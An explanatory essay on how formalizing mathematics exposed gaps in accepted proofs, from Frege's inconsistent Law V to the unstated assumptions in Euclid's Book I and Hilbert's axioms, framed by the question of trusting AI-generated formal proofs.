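# What formalizing mathematics revealed about gaps in accepted proofs, and what it means for trusting proofs written by AI

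## What is a formal proof, and what counts as a gap?

A mathematical proof is an argument that derives a statement from statements mathematicians already accept. For most of history, people have written proofs in ordinary language and others have checked them by reading. Since the late nineteenth century, logicians have also known how to write proofs in an artificial language with rules so exact that checking a proof takes no understanding of the mathematics, and a computer can do it. Mathematicians call the translation of existing mathematics into such a language *formalization*. It has confirmed a great deal, but it has also revealed that some widely accepted proofs relied on an unstated assumption, skipped a step or, more rarely, ended in a false statement.

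These flaws matter more now that AI systems write proofs, including formal ones. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, gives two examples. On September 4, 2026, Anthropic announced that AI had translated the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into 13 million lines of formal code in 11 days. On September 8, OpenAI announced a new result about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, together with a formal version. No one is going to read 13 million lines, so a person deciding whether to believe such a result has to rely on either an argument that reads well or a program's check of the proof. To weigh these, they need to know what a proof is and how it can fail.

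An *informal proof* is a proof written in ordinary mathematical language for human readers. *Mathematical Proof Between Generations* (2022) gives a working definition of it as a sequence of arguments that convinces an educated reader. The usual defence of this loose standard is that the reader can ask "why?" at any step, the writer can insert smaller steps, and the process would eventually reach the axioms, although almost no one carries it that far.

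In a *formal proof*, every step follows from stated axioms by stated rules, so a program can check it. An *axiom* is a statement assumed without proof. A *rule of inference* lets one derive a new statement from earlier statements of a certain form. The best-known rule, modus ponens, derives B from A and "if A then B". A *theorem* is any statement that can be derived this way. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, credits David Hilbert with defining a proof as a list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows by modus ponens from two earlier ones. Nesterov knows of no mathematician who ever submitted a paper in that form.

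Length is one obvious reason. Hales's 2008 article *Formal Proof* cites a calculation for the foundations laid down by Bourbaki, the pen name of a group of mainly French mathematicians. The definition of the number 1 takes more than 4 trillion of Bourbaki's primitive symbols to write out.

### A very small axiom system

Three axioms from plane geometry will do as an example. They concern points, lines and the relation "lies on", and nothing else.

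1. For any two different points, exactly one line passes through both.
2. Every line has at least two points on it.
3. There are three points that do not all lie on one line.

Two lines are *parallel* if they have no point in common. The University of Kentucky's *Incidence Geometry*, a set of course notes, derives a small theorem from these axioms: two different lines that are not parallel meet in exactly one point. In outline the proof runs:

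1. ℓ and m are different lines and are not parallel (given).
2. ℓ and m share at least one point (line 1 and the meaning of "parallel").
3. Suppose that they share two different points, A and B.
4. Exactly one line passes through A and B (axiom 1).
5. Then ℓ and m are the same line, which contradicts line 1.
6. So ℓ and m share exactly one point.

The notes also contain a short prose version of the argument, which is classed there as rigorous but not formal. Strictly, the numbered version is not formal either. It is still in English, and a program would need symbols for "share" and "passes through", and a named rule for the move from line 5 to line 6.

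The axioms leave open what a point or a line is. A *model* is a structure in which the axioms are true, and it need not look like geometry. In one model, the points are the letters a, b and c, and the lines are the pairs {a,b}, {a,c} and {b,c}. Any two letters appear together in exactly one pair, every pair has two letters, and no pair contains all three, so the axioms hold, and so does every theorem that follows from them. The model shows that the axioms are *consistent*, meaning that no contradiction follows from them, because a contradiction cannot be true in any structure.

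Models can also show that a statement cannot be proved from the axioms, because the axioms do not prove anything that is false in one of their models. The Euclidean parallel postulate says that for each line and each point off it, exactly one line through the point is parallel to the first. In the three-letter model, any two lines share a letter, so there are no parallels and the postulate is false. If we add a fourth letter, d, and let all six pairs be lines, the postulate is true. The only line through c that shares no letter with {a,b} is {c,d}, and there is likewise exactly one parallel for every other choice of line and point off it. With five letters and all pairs as lines, the postulate is false again, because {c,d} and {c,e} are both parallel to {a,b}.

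All three structures satisfy the axioms, so the postulate can be neither proved nor refuted from them. Logicians call such a statement *independent* of the axioms. Anyone who wants to use the postulate has to add it as an axiom.

### What a proof assistant does

A *proof assistant* is software that people or AI systems use to write and check formal proofs. Well-known examples include Isabelle, HOL Light and Rocq (formerly Coq). Lean, which Leo de Moura introduced in 2013 while at Microsoft, is the most popular among mathematicians.

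The work begins with a statement in the system's own language. *Can you prove that a proof doesn’t use a specific axiom?* (2026) gives a short example in Lean, `theorem usesByCases (P : Prop) : P ∨ ¬ P`. It means that for every proposition P, either P or not P holds.

Next the writer supplies a proof, usually using *tactics*, short commands such as "split into the case where P holds and the case where it does not". Lean runs the tactics to build a *proof term*, a complete record of the argument in a much simpler core language.

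The *kernel*, the small part of a proof assistant that accepts or rejects each proof, then checks that term. According to Lean's reference manual, mistakes in a tactic, however elaborate, do not threaten the system's soundness, because the kernel checks whatever the tactic produces. Rocq follows the same principle, which its manual calls the de Bruijn criterion, after N. G. de Bruijn, who designed the first general proof-checking program in 1968. The trusted part can be very small. According to Hales, HOL Light in 2008 had ten rules of inference, three mathematical axioms and a kernel of fewer than 500 lines. A few kernels have nevertheless contained faults that let false proofs through.

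Finally, the user can check which axioms a proof uses. Lean's `#print axioms` command lists every axiom on which the proof relies, directly or through other proofs. For "P or not P" it lists Lean's three standard axioms, `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`. Few readers would expect this proof to use `Classical.choice`, a principle for choosing an element from any non-empty collection. For the theorem that a + b = b + a for whole numbers, the command lists no axioms. If a writer has left a hole in a proof and marked it with the word `sorry`, the list includes `sorryAx`. Any other unfamiliar name is worth checking, since someone may have declared an axiom of their own. None of this establishes whether the statement is the one its author had in mind, as Lean's manual explains.

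A new proof in Lean can cite any of the formal definitions and theorems in Mathlib, a library Lean's users share, instead of starting from the axioms. By Hales's count, Mathlib holds nearly 300,000 theorems and over 100,000 definitions.

### When does a missing step matter?

A *gap* is a place where an informal proof does not establish the next step from what its author has stated or proved. By this definition, most published proofs have gaps, and most of the gaps are harmless. In *Mathematical Rigor, Proof Gap and the Validity of Mathematical Inference*, Hamami examines three attempts to use the idea of formal proof to give a stricter definition that covers only harmful gaps, and finds problems with each.

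If a gap is any step for which the author has not written out a formal derivation, then nearly every accepted proof has many gaps. If a gap is a step for which no formal derivation exists, then one could "prove" the prime number theorem, which describes how thinly the primes are spread, by writing down the axioms and then the theorem. That proof would have no gap, because a formal derivation does exist. Hamami's remaining candidate is a step that one cannot *routinely* turn into a formal derivation. This is probably closest to what mathematicians mean, but Hamami could find no precise sense for "routinely", and people who formalized proofs by hand almost never found the work routine. AI has since made the work much faster, but that probably does not fix the definition, because a system that fills in a missing step with an argument the author never had has repaired the proof rather than shown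 that it was complete.

Hamami borrows a classification from the philosopher Don Fallis that sorts gaps by what the author did. In an *enthymematic* gap, the author worked out the steps but left them unwritten, usually because readers can supply them. In an *untraversed* gap, the author never checked that the steps work. In an *inferential* gap, the reasoning the author had in mind is not a proof. All three can look the same to a reader, who may see only the word "clearly". For *Acceptable gaps in mathematical proofs* (2020), Andersen interviewed mathematicians about how they referee papers. They often leave gaps on purpose, and their refereeing limits how many gaps of certain kinds reach print.

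Standards of proof also change over time. Hamami adds a category for steps that mathematicians accepted at the time but that don't meet later standards, such as reading a fact off a diagram in Greek geometry.

### Five kinds of flaw

In judging a result, the author's state of mind matters less than whether anyone can repair the proof and how much work the repair would take. The later sections refer to five kinds of flaw.

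1. *An unstated assumption.* The proof uses something that does not follow from the axioms and hypotheses given. Euclid's first construction, as Hales points out, takes for granted that two circles meet, though no axiom guarantees it.
2. *A missing step that can be filled.* The step does follow, and the author left out the reason. *ProofFlow* (2025) records a proof of the inequality (X·Y)² ≤ X²Y² that argues from the zeros of a quadratic polynomial and overlooks the case Y = 0, where there is no quadratic but the inequality only requires 0 ≤ 0.
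3. *A broken proof of a true theorem.* The argument fails, and the statement is true for other reasons. In 1995 a memory error led to the false claim that a program called REVEAL had solved the Robbins conjecture, a question about the axioms of Boolean algebra, which a different program really did prove in 1996.
4. *A false theorem.* The statement itself has a counterexample. One statement on a list in *Beyond Compilation* (2026) equates the angle between X and its rotation through θ with θ itself, which is false once θ exceeds 180 degrees, because the ordinary angle between two directions never does.
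5. *Inconsistent axioms.* The assumptions contradict one another, so a proof from them is no evidence of anything.

An unstated assumption is easy to confuse with a step that can be filled in, and models are the tool for telling them apart. Suppose a proof from the three axioms above contains the step "take a point that is not on ℓ". Axiom 3 gives three points that do not all lie on one line, so at least one of them is off ℓ, and this fills the step. Now suppose the proof contains the step "draw the parallel to ℓ through P". The three-letter model satisfies the axioms but has no such line, so the step cannot be derived from them and the proof needs another axiom.

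### Frege's system and Russell's paradox

Inconsistent axioms are the most damaging of the five flaws. *More on the Axioms of Plane Geometry* explains that from a contradiction one can prove every statement and its negation. Checking the steps won't reveal the problem, because every step may be correct. The classic case is that of Gottlob Frege, a logician who took more care over gaps than anyone before him.

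In *Basic Laws of Arithmetic* (two volumes, 1893 and 1903), Frege set out to derive arithmetic using only basic laws of logic, rules of inference and explicit definitions. He imposed these limits "to keep the chain of inferences free of gaps" (quoted in Heck 2019), so that nothing intuitive could slip in unnoticed.

One of the basic laws, the fifth, concerns *extensions*. The extension of a concept f, written here as εf, is the collection of the things that fall under f. Law V reads: εf = εg exactly when f and g apply to the same things. It looks harmless. For Frege, x is a member of a collection if the collection is the extension of some concept under which x falls. Suppose, then, that x is a member of εf. It falls under some concept g with εg = εf, law V makes f and g apply to the same things, and so x falls under f. The converse is immediate. Hence membership in εf and falling under f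 always coincide, whatever concept f may be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Russell’s Paradox* sets out this derivation in full, and the contradiction takes three more lines (∈ means "is a member of", ∉ "is not a member of" and ⇔ "exactly when"):

1. For every concept f and every x: x ∈ εf ⇔ f(x).
2. Let f be the concept "is not a member of itself", and call its extension R. Then for every x: x ∈ R ⇔ x ∉ x.
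3. R is itself one of the things that x may stand for. So R ∈ R ⇔ R ∉ R.

Bertrand Russell found the paradox in 1901 and wrote to Frege about it on June 16, 1902, when the second volume was in press. Frege saw the difficulty immediately, replied that law V was false, and hastily added an appendix to the book. It began, "Hardly anything more unfortunate can befall a scientific writer" (in the translation printed with Russell's letter). In the appendix, Frege proposed a weaker law V, which also failed. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Russell’s Paradox*, the new law can hold only where there is at most one object, but Frege's system contains two, the truth values true and false.

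The contradiction came from law V, one of Frege's axioms, and not from a missing step. Frege had written down every assumption, so he could say which one was at fault. His conclusions about numbers survived, because later logicians found they could derive arithmetic without law V, from the more modest principle that the number of Fs equals the number of Gs exactly when the Fs can be paired off with the Gs.

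Two repairs followed. In 1908 Ernst Zermelo proposed axioms under which an arbitrary condition can pick out a subset of an existing set but cannot define a new set by itself. Russell sorted objects into levels, or *types*, an idea from which Lean descends. In type theory, as Hales puts it, an attempt to create something like R is a syntax error, so Russell's contradiction cannot arise. Nobody can use the standard axioms of set theory to prove that they contain no other contradiction, unless the axioms are inconsistent and therefore prove everything. Logicians can instead show that one system is consistent if another is. Hales cites a 1997 paper by B. Werner that translates set theory into the kind of type theory Lean uses, and translates one version of that type theory back into set theory with added axioms about very large sets. A contradiction in that version would therefore also produce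 a contradiction in the enlarged set theory.

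## What did Euclid assume without saying so?

Several proofs in the *Elements*, which Euclid wrote in Alexandria around 300 BCE, need axioms that Euclid never listed. Mathematicians nevertheless treated the book as the model of rigorous argument for about two thousand years. Frege's system had a different problem, since it failed because of an axiom it should not have included.

In Book I, Euclid proves 48 propositions, ending with Pythagoras's theorem and its converse. He starts from five postulates. The first three allow the reader to draw a straight line between two points, to extend a line, and to draw a circle with any centre and radius. The fourth is that all right angles are equal. The fifth, the parallel postulate, gives a condition on angles under which two lines must meet. Euclid also lists five "common notions", which are general principles about size, such as "the whole is greater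 than the part". "I.16" means Proposition 16 of Book I.

### Proposition I.1

The first proposition constructs an equilateral triangle on a given line AB. Euclid draws a circle with centre A through B and a circle with centre B through A, and takes C to be a point where they cross. AB and AC are radii of the first circle, and AB and BC are radii of the second, so all three sides are equal.

Nothing in the postulates guarantees that the circles cross. If A is at (0,0) and B is at (1,0), the circles are x² + y² = 1 and (x−1)² + y² = 1. Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = 1/2, so y² = 3/4 and the circles meet at (1/2, √3/2) and (1/2, −√3/2). If the plane contained only points whose coordinates are both rational (ratios of integers), both crossing points would be missing, because √3 is irrational. The circle about A would still have a point inside the other circle, B, and a point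 outside it, (−1,0), but the two circles would have no point in common.

This rational plane is a model of Euclid's postulates. One can join any two points, extend any line, and draw a circle about one point through another. Right angles are still equal. Two lines that cross in the ordinary plane still cross, because finding the crossing point takes only addition, subtraction, multiplication and division, which always turn fractions into fractions. But the rational plane contains no equilateral triangle. A triangle with rational corners has a rational area. An equilateral triangle of side s has area s²√3/4, which would be irrational here because s² is rational by Pythagoras's theorem. Proposition I.1 therefore does not follow from the postulates. Proposition I.3, which cuts off from a longer line a part equal to a shorter one, also fails. The line from (0,0) to (1,1) has length √2, and the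 horizontal axis has no point at that distance from (0,0).

In *A formal system for Euclid's Elements*, Avigad, Dean and Mumma (2008) explain the gap in terms of numbers. Euclid's constructions work in any plane whose coordinates come from a number system in which every non-negative number has a square root. The usual geometric repair is the *circle–circle axiom*: two circles meet if one has a point inside the other and a point outside it. The companion *line–circle axiom*, which Euclid needs in I.2 and I.12, covers a line through a point inside a circle. In *Euclid after Computer Proof-Checking*, Beeson (2021) follows the historian Vincenzo De Risi in crediting a writer named Richard with first recognizing, in 1645, that the proof of I.1 needs an axiom. Others had noticed the gap earlier but had not filled it.

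Even if C exists, Euclid has not shown that A, B and C form a triangle, because they might all lie on one line. This gap is much less serious, because a reader can fill it. If the three points were on a line, one of them would lie between the other two. Suppose it is B. Then AB would be a part of AC and also equal to it, which contradicts the common notion that the whole is greater than the part. The same argument works if A or C is in the middle. Euclid could have written this in a sentence or two. However, De Risi concludes, in a careful study that Beeson cites, that the original text contained only three of the five common notions and that this one was not among them.

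### Superposition, coinciding points and sides of a line

Proposition I.4 states that two triangles are congruent (have equal sides and equal angles) if two sides and the angle between them are equal in both. Euclid proves it by *superposition*, placing one triangle on the other and observing that the corners coincide. None of his postulates concerns moving a figure. A construction cannot replace the movement, because copying an angle to a new place is Proposition I.23, which depends indirectly on I.4. Modern systems take the result, or something equivalent to it, as an axiom.

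In Proposition I.9, Euclid bisects an angle with corner A. He marks points D and E on the two sides at equal distances from A, uses I.1 to build an equilateral triangle DEF on DE, and joins A to F. If the angle is 60 degrees, triangle ADE is already equilateral, so the point F that I.1 supplies may be A itself, leaving no line to draw. Using the equilateral triangle on the far side of DE would avoid the problem, but I.1 provides only one triangle and gives no choice of side.

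F also might not fall inside the angle, or even lie in the same plane. Beeson, Narboux and Wiedijk (2018) point out in *Proof-checking Euclid* that no axiom restricts Book I to a plane. They add that this was probably deliberate, since Euclid goes on to solid geometry and defines parallel lines as lines *in the same plane* that never meet. Without such an axiom, the "circles" of I.1 could be spheres, and the two spheres would intersect in a whole circle of points.

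Scholars disagree about how bad this is. Beeson and colleagues call the proof "fatally flawed", while Avigad and colleagues think Euclid should have said a few more words. How serious the gap is depends largely on how strong a version of I.1 one allows. If an axiom supplies a crossing point on whichever side of the line one chooses, the proof only has to rule out a few positions for F. Beeson and colleagues object that such an axiom would amount to assuming that midpoints and perpendiculars exist, which Euclid meant to prove.

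Beeson's later article adopts a repair suggested by Proclus, a fifth-century commentator on Euclid. Let C be the vertex of the angle, and let A and B be points on its sides at equal distances from C. Let E be a point on the side through A and D a point on the side through B, with AE equal to BD, and let AD and BE cross at F. Triangles ABE and BAD are congruent by I.4, so triangle FAB is isosceles, with FA equal to FB. The matching sides of triangles ACF and BCF are then equal, so CF bisects the angle. This construction avoids the problem of coinciding points because it doesn't use an equilateral triangle. Proclus lacked an axiom to guarantee that AD and BE cross.

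Proposition I.7 has a stranger fault. It states that if C and D are on the same side of AB, with AC equal to AD and BC equal to BD, then C and D are the same point. Euclid supposes that they are different and joins them. Triangles ACD and BCD are isosceles, so angle ACD equals angle ADC, and angle BCD equals angle BDC. In the figure, ACD is larger than BCD, and BDC is larger than ADC. Putting these together,

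BDC > ADC = ACD > BCD = BDC,

which is impossible.

This argument never uses the hypothesis that C and D are on the same side of AB. A valid proof must use it, because the proposition is false without it. Let A be (0,0), B be (1,0), C be (1/2, 1) and D be (1/2, −1). Then AC = AD and BC = BD, as the proposition requires, but C and D are different points. The angles ACD and BCD are equal by symmetry, so the inequality that Euclid read off the figure does not hold. Euclid could not have used the hypothesis properly, since the *Elements* never defines "same side". Beeson and colleagues use a definition from the logician Alfred Tarski, in which two points are on opposite sides of a line if the line passes between them, and on the same side if some third point is on the opposite side from both.

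The last line of Euclid's argument also relies on the seemingly obvious principle that an angle cannot be less than itself. If one defines "less than" for angles in terms of points, this principle is a theorem, and Beeson's formal proof of it runs to 463 lines. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko (2021), in *Commentary to Book I of the Elements*, argue that this definition misreads Euclid, who treated "greater than" as a basic notion and took for granted that exactly one of "less", "equal" and "greater" holds. On their reading, the step is an unwritten axiom and needs no proof, but neither reading justifies the inequalities that Euclid takes from the figure.

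### Proposition I.16 and Pasch's axiom

Extend side BC of a triangle ABC to a point D beyond C. Proposition I.16 states that the exterior angle ACD is greater than the angle at A, and also greater than the angle at B. Euclid later needs this for the theory of parallel lines, so a good deal depends on it. For the angle at A, the proof runs:

1. Let E be the midpoint of AC. Extend BE beyond E to F, so that EF equals BE.
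2. Triangles AEB and CEF are congruent by I.4, since the angles at E are opposite each other and therefore equal.
3. So the angle at A equals angle ECF.
4. Angle ECF is part of angle ECD, which is the exterior angle. The whole is greater than the part.

Step 4 is the one that depends on the picture. Why should F lie inside the angle ECD?

On a sphere, F need not lie inside angle ECD. The counterpart of a straight line there is a great circle, such as the equator or a meridian. Put A at the north pole and B and C on the equator, 90 degrees apart. All three angles of the triangle are right angles, and so is the exterior angle at C, so the exterior angle is not greater than the angle at A. Steps 1 to 3 are still correct. E is halfway down the meridian from A to C, which puts it 90 degrees from B. Extending BE by another 90 degrees gives F, which is the point opposite B and so is also on the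 equator. F therefore lies on the line CD, and angle ECF is the whole of angle ECD. If B and C are instead 120 degrees apart, the angle at A is 120 degrees, the exterior angle is still 90, and F is south of the equator, outside angle ECD.

Some property of the plane must therefore put F inside the angle, and Euclid never stated it. The German mathematician Moritz Pasch did in 1882. *Pasch's axiom* states that if a line in the plane of a triangle crosses one side and does not pass through a corner, it also crosses one of the other two sides. In other words, a line that enters a triangle has to leave it. According to Beeson, De Risi found the same axiom in Roberval's work from two centuries before Pasch.

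Applying the axiom to triangle BED and the line through C and F repairs I.16. That line crosses side BD at C, so it must also cross BE or ED. It meets the line BE at F, which is beyond E, and two straight lines meet only once, so it cannot also cross the side BE. It therefore crosses ED at some point H between E and D. Angle ECF is the same as angle ECH, which is part of ECD. The argument fails on a sphere because two great circles meet twice.

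Pasch also treated "between" as needing its own axioms, which Euclid does not give. Seven years later Giuseppe Peano gave two versions of Pasch's axiom, now known as inner Pasch and outer Pasch. Both mention only betweenness, so they do not have to assume that everything lies in one plane. Inner Pasch also implies that H lies between C and F, which the proof of I.16 needs. Beeson and colleagues used inner Pasch 36 times and outer Pasch 31 times in their corrected Book I.

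### A proof that all triangles are isosceles

Euclid's figures in these proofs happen to show the points in the right places. A figure that misplaces them can lead to a false conclusion, as in a well-known fallacy that begins with any triangle ABC.

1. Let O be the point where the bisector of the angle at A meets the perpendicular bisector of BC. (If these two lines are parallel, or are the same line, then AB equals AC and there is nothing to prove.)
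2. Drop perpendiculars from O to AB, meeting it at P, and to AC, meeting it at Q. The right-angled triangles APO and AQO share the side AO and have equal angles at A, so AP = AQ and OP = OQ.
3. O is on the perpendicular bisector of BC, so OB = OC. The right-angled triangles OPB and OQC therefore agree in two sides, and PB = QC.
4. Hence AB = AP + PB = AQ + QC = AC.

So every triangle has two equal sides, and by repeating the argument at another corner one can make it equilateral.

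The proof fails for the triangle with A at (0,0), B at (4,0) and C at (0,3), whose sides AB and AC have lengths 4 and 3. The two bisectors meet at O = (3.5, 3.5), outside the triangle. The perpendiculars from O meet the lines AB and AC at P = (3.5, 0) and Q = (0, 3.5). All the equalities in steps 2 and 3 are correct: AP and AQ are both 3.5, and PB and QC are both 0.5. But P is between A and B, while Q is half a unit beyond C. So AB = 3.5 + 0.5 = 4, and AC = 3.5 − 0.5 = 3. The only mistake is a plus sign in step 4, which assumes that Q lies between A and C.

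The usual figure for this fallacy puts O inside the triangle, which makes the plus sign look obvious. A careful drawing would expose the mistake here, but not when AB and AC are nearly equal. QC is always half the difference between those sides, so with sides of 4 and 3.98, Q is only 0.01 beyond C, too little to see in a sketch.

Placing Q between A and C because the diagram shows it there is the same sort of step as Euclid's placing F inside the angle ECD. Euclid's step is true and can be proved with Pasch's axiom, while the step in the fallacy is false, but nothing in the written argument shows this difference.

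### The computer check of Book I

Hilbert and Tarski both gave axioms for geometry, but neither used them to work through Euclid's own proofs one by one. According to Beeson and colleagues, no one had formally analyzed those proofs by 2017. They set out to prove all 48 propositions of Book I from axioms close to Euclid's, following his proofs wherever possible, and to check the result with proof assistants.

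Most of their axioms are about points. The two main basic relations are "B is between A and C" and "AB is equal to CD". Two points represent a line and three represent an angle. The language also has names for circles and a relation of "equal figures" for the second half of Book I, where Euclid compares areas without defining area. They wrote each proof as a list of lines in a small language of their own, with most lines citing an axiom, a definition or an earlier result. A master list fixed the order of the results so that no proof could cite a later one. A program written for the project caught errors as they worked. Short scripts then translated the finished proofs for two established proof assistants, HOL Light and Rocq, whose kernels accepted them. Checking took several minutes in HOL Light and about 90 seconds in Rocq.

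Formalizing the 48 propositions took 235 theorems. About seventy of the extra ones belong to what Beeson and colleagues call "Book Zero", which covers the order of points on a line and similar matters that come before anything in Euclid. Another hundred or so fill gaps in the propositions or are variants of them. One lemma, which the proofs use 19 times, is that if lines AB and CD are parallel and a line from A to D crosses the line BC, it does so between B and C. Another is that a square is a parallelogram, which Euclid relies on in proving Pythagoras's theorem but never proves.

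Beeson and colleagues found that Euclid's proofs repeatedly fail to show that:

- a point in the figure exists, such as the crossing point of two lines or circles;
- three points that are not on one line in the figure are in fact not on one line;
- a point is between two others;
- two points are distinct;
- two points are on the same side, or on opposite sides, of a line.

Most of these gaps are easy to fill, but filling them takes many steps. Beeson reports that more than half of all the inferences were about whether points lie on one line. The formal proof of I.16 has about 120 inferences, of which only 15 are nontrivial.

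Other faults required new proofs, which changed the order of the book. They proved the early propositions in the order 1, 3, 15, 5, 4, 10, 12, 7, 6, 8, 9, 11. I.7 had to wait for I.12, for instance, because the only correct proof they could find uses perpendiculars. They used an argument that Haragauri Gupta discovered in 1965 to prove that a line has a midpoint (I.10) before proving that an angle has a bisector (I.9). That change turned out to be unnecessary, since Proclus's proof of I.9 lets the two stay in Euclid's order. After the early propositions, they could mostly follow Euclid until I.44.

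Book I contains unstated assumptions, missing steps and at least a couple of broken proofs, but all 48 of its propositions are true in the plane. In this sense, Beeson and colleagues agree with a geometer who told them that "there are no errors in Euclid". With Tarski's definition of "same side", the propositions are even true in spaces of any higher dimension. This is reassuring about Euclid's judgment, but it is weaker evidence for his method, since the isosceles fallacy uses the same kind of step to reach a false conclusion.

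Beeson and colleagues also found a serious error in their own axioms. When they tried to prove, as a check, that the axioms are true in the ordinary coordinate plane, they discovered that two of their original axioms about area contradicted each other. One allowed them to paste two triangles together along a shared side to make a quadrilateral, which could have a dent in it. The other allowed them to cut a triangle off a quadrilateral. If the quadrilateral is dented, that triangle can lie outside it, so "removing" the triangle makes the area larger. They restricted the pasting axiom to rule this out. Proving the area axioms true took about 6,000 lines in HOL Light, nearly 2,000 of them to prove that congruent triangles have equal areas.

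### Do Euclid's diagrams follow rules?

For two thousand years, people in different cultures read, taught and added to Euclid's proofs with hardly any confusion about which steps were allowed. This is odd if the proofs are full of gaps. Avigad and colleagues explain it by arguing that Euclid used diagrams according to strict rules that no one had written down.

They build on an observation by the philosopher Ken Manders, who divided the claims in a geometric proof into two kinds. *Co-exact* claims stay true under a slight distortion of the drawing. For example, two lines cross, a point is between two others, or one angle contains another. *Exact* claims, such as that two lengths are equal, fail under the slightest distortion. Manders noticed that Euclid takes only co-exact claims from the diagram and always argues for exact claims in the text, even when two lines look equal.

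This distinction alone would not stop the isosceles fallacy, because "Q is between A and C" is a co-exact claim. Avigad and colleagues therefore add the condition that one may infer from a drawing only what the construction guarantees in every correct drawing. Suppose that points c and d are on opposite sides of the line through a and b, and that the line through c and d crosses it at e. One may infer that e is between c and d, because it must be. In a particular drawing e might also be between a and b, but one may not infer this, because another correct drawing could put e elsewhere on the line. The fallacy breaks this rule because its construction does not guarantee that Q is between A and C.

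They turned these ideas into a formal system called E. It has rules for constructing points, lines and circles, for making inferences from the diagram, and for connecting the diagram with lengths, angles and areas. E represents the diagram as a list of facts, so a proof needs no picture. They show that, leaving areas aside, E proves exactly those statements of the relevant form that hold for ruler-and-compass constructions.

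If one accepts these rules, several complaints against Euclid disappear. In I.1, one can infer directly from the diagram that the circles cross, because each passes through the centre of the other. The steps that need Pasch's axiom also become inferences from the diagram. E even allows a limited form of superposition. One may reason as if a copy of the triangle were already in position, but only to reach conclusions about objects that were there before.

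Other gaps remain gaps in E:

- In I.1, E requires a short argument that the three points are not on one line.
- In I.2, Euclid extends a line until it meets a circle, which requires a certain point to be inside the circle. This depends on comparing two lengths, so one cannot read it off the diagram.
- In I.9, Euclid has to rule out the cases in which F is on or outside the sides of the angle.
- I.35 states that two parallelograms on the same base and between the same parallels have equal areas. The figures can overlap in three different ways, and Euclid's proof covers one.
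- In I.42 and I.45, Euclid takes it for granted that certain lines meet. This needs the parallel postulate, which Euclid does cite for the same purpose in I.44.

The defence has critics. Błaszczyk and Petiurenko complain that Avigad and colleagues claim to capture Books I to IV but work through only three propositions (the paper in fact treats a fourth, I.12). Beeson and colleagues note that E needs many rules, including 20 for constructions and 34 for inferences from the diagram. They add that Nathaniel Miller showed two earlier systems of diagram rules, Isabel Luengo's and John Mumma's, to be inconsistent. So even if Euclid's readers followed definite rules, writing them down correctly was hard.

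A later paper, *Autoformalizing Euclidean Geometry* (2024), supports the defence. It formalizes all 48 propositions in Lean, leaving the diagram reasoning implicit, and follows Euclid's text closely. It reports several small gaps, mostly omitted cases that a modern author might also leave to the reader. It describes only one omission as questionable, in I.24, where Euclid treats an easy case and skips a harder one. This is consistent with the long list of corrections that Beeson and colleagues made, because they required proofs of the inferences that the Lean project accepted from the diagram. The rational plane still shows that Euclid's stated postulates are not enough for I.1, but Avigad and colleagues explain well why readers who shared the unstated rules so rarely went wrong.

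## Did Hilbert's axioms close the gaps?

David Hilbert lectured on Euclidean geometry at Göttingen in the winter of 1898–99 and published the results in June 1899. The English translation, *The Foundations of Geometry* (Hilbert, 1902), describes the goal as "a simple and complete set of independent axioms" from which the most important theorems would follow. The new axioms closed most of the gaps in Euclid. But the axioms in the first edition still did not guarantee that Euclid's circles cross, and some of them were redundant. The first edition also gave no proof of a theorem that turned out to be hard to prove.

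### The five groups of axioms

Hilbert starts with three kinds of undefined things, called points, lines and planes. He then gives twenty axioms, in five groups, for how they relate to one another.

1. *Connection* (seven axioms). Two points determine exactly one line, three points that are not on one line determine exactly one plane, and so on. Euclid's first postulate does not rule out a second line between the same two points. In the proof of I.4, as Błaszczyk and Petiurenko point out, Euclid relies on an ad hoc rule that two straight lines cannot enclose an area.
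2. *Order* (five axioms). These govern the word "between" and include Pasch's axiom, which the proof of I.16 needs. They also imply that a line divides the rest of a plane into two sides, which gives a meaning to "same side", the phrase that Euclid left undefined in I.7.
3. *Parallels* (one axiom). Through a point off a line there is exactly one parallel to it. This replaces Euclid's fifth postulate.
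4. *Congruence* (six axioms). One can copy a length or an angle to a new place in exactly one way. A version of side-angle-side, Euclid's I.4, replaces the argument by superposition.
5. *Continuity* (one axiom, named after Archimedes). If one lays copies of a segment end to end along a longer segment, one eventually passes its far end. Scott and Fleuriot (2019), in *Where Are the Natural Numbers in Hilbert's Foundations of Geometry?*, observe that Euclid worded this principle as a definition but used it as an axiom.

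Some of Euclid's axioms became theorems in Hilbert's system, and vice versa. Hilbert proves Euclid's fourth postulate, that all right angles are equal, and remarks that Euclid was wrong to treat it as an axiom. He also assumes that one can copy a length to another point, which Euclid proves in Proposition I.2. Beeson objects to this assumption on the principle that one should prove whatever one can.

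### Mugs, tables and chairs

Hilbert reportedly said that the proofs should still work if one replaced "point", "line" and "plane" with "mug", "table" and "chair". The aim was to keep readers from using their own picture of space to fill in a missing axiom. In Euclid's proof of I.16, readers can see from the figure that F lies inside the angle. Once the words are replaced, they can't rely on the figure, so the author has to cite an axiom. A proof that passes this test is valid in every model of the axioms.

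Henri Poincaré, reviewing the book, compared the idea to a machine that takes in axioms and turns out theorems. People don't work this way. Scott (2015), in *Ordered Geometry in Hilbert's Grundlagen der Geometrie*, suspects that Hilbert's proofs would be very hard to follow if someone made the substitution. A proof assistant always checks proofs without relying on the familiar meanings of the words.

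### Why side-angle-side has to be an axiom

Hilbert showed that side-angle-side does not follow from the other axioms, although Euclid's use of superposition suggests that it might follow from something simpler. He gave a model in which the other axioms are all true and side-angle-side is false. His model uses a skewed formula for distance, but the *taxicab distance* gives the same result with easier arithmetic. It is the sum of the horizontal and vertical distances between two points, as a taxi would drive on a square grid, so the distance from (0,0) to (1,1) is 2.

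Keep the ordinary points, lines and angles of the plane, but measure every length by taxicab distance. The axioms of connection, order and parallels do not mention length, so they remain true. Along any one line, the taxicab distance is a fixed multiple of the ordinary distance. One can therefore still copy a length in exactly one way, add lengths, and pass the end of any segment by laying off a shorter one. Now compare two triangles, each with a right angle at the origin:

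- A = (0,0), B = (2,0), C = (0,2). AB and AC have length 2, and BC has length 4.
- A′ = (0,0), B′ = (1,1), C′ = (−1,1). A′B′ and A′C′ have length 2, and B′C′ also has length 2.

Two triangles in this plane agree in two sides and the angle between them, but their third sides differ. Since side-angle-side is true in the ordinary plane and false in this one, it is independent of the other axioms.

Superposition assumes a geometry in which figures keep their lengths when they move. This assumption fails in the model, where turning the first triangle by 45 degrees about the origin lengthens its legs from 2 to about 2.83.

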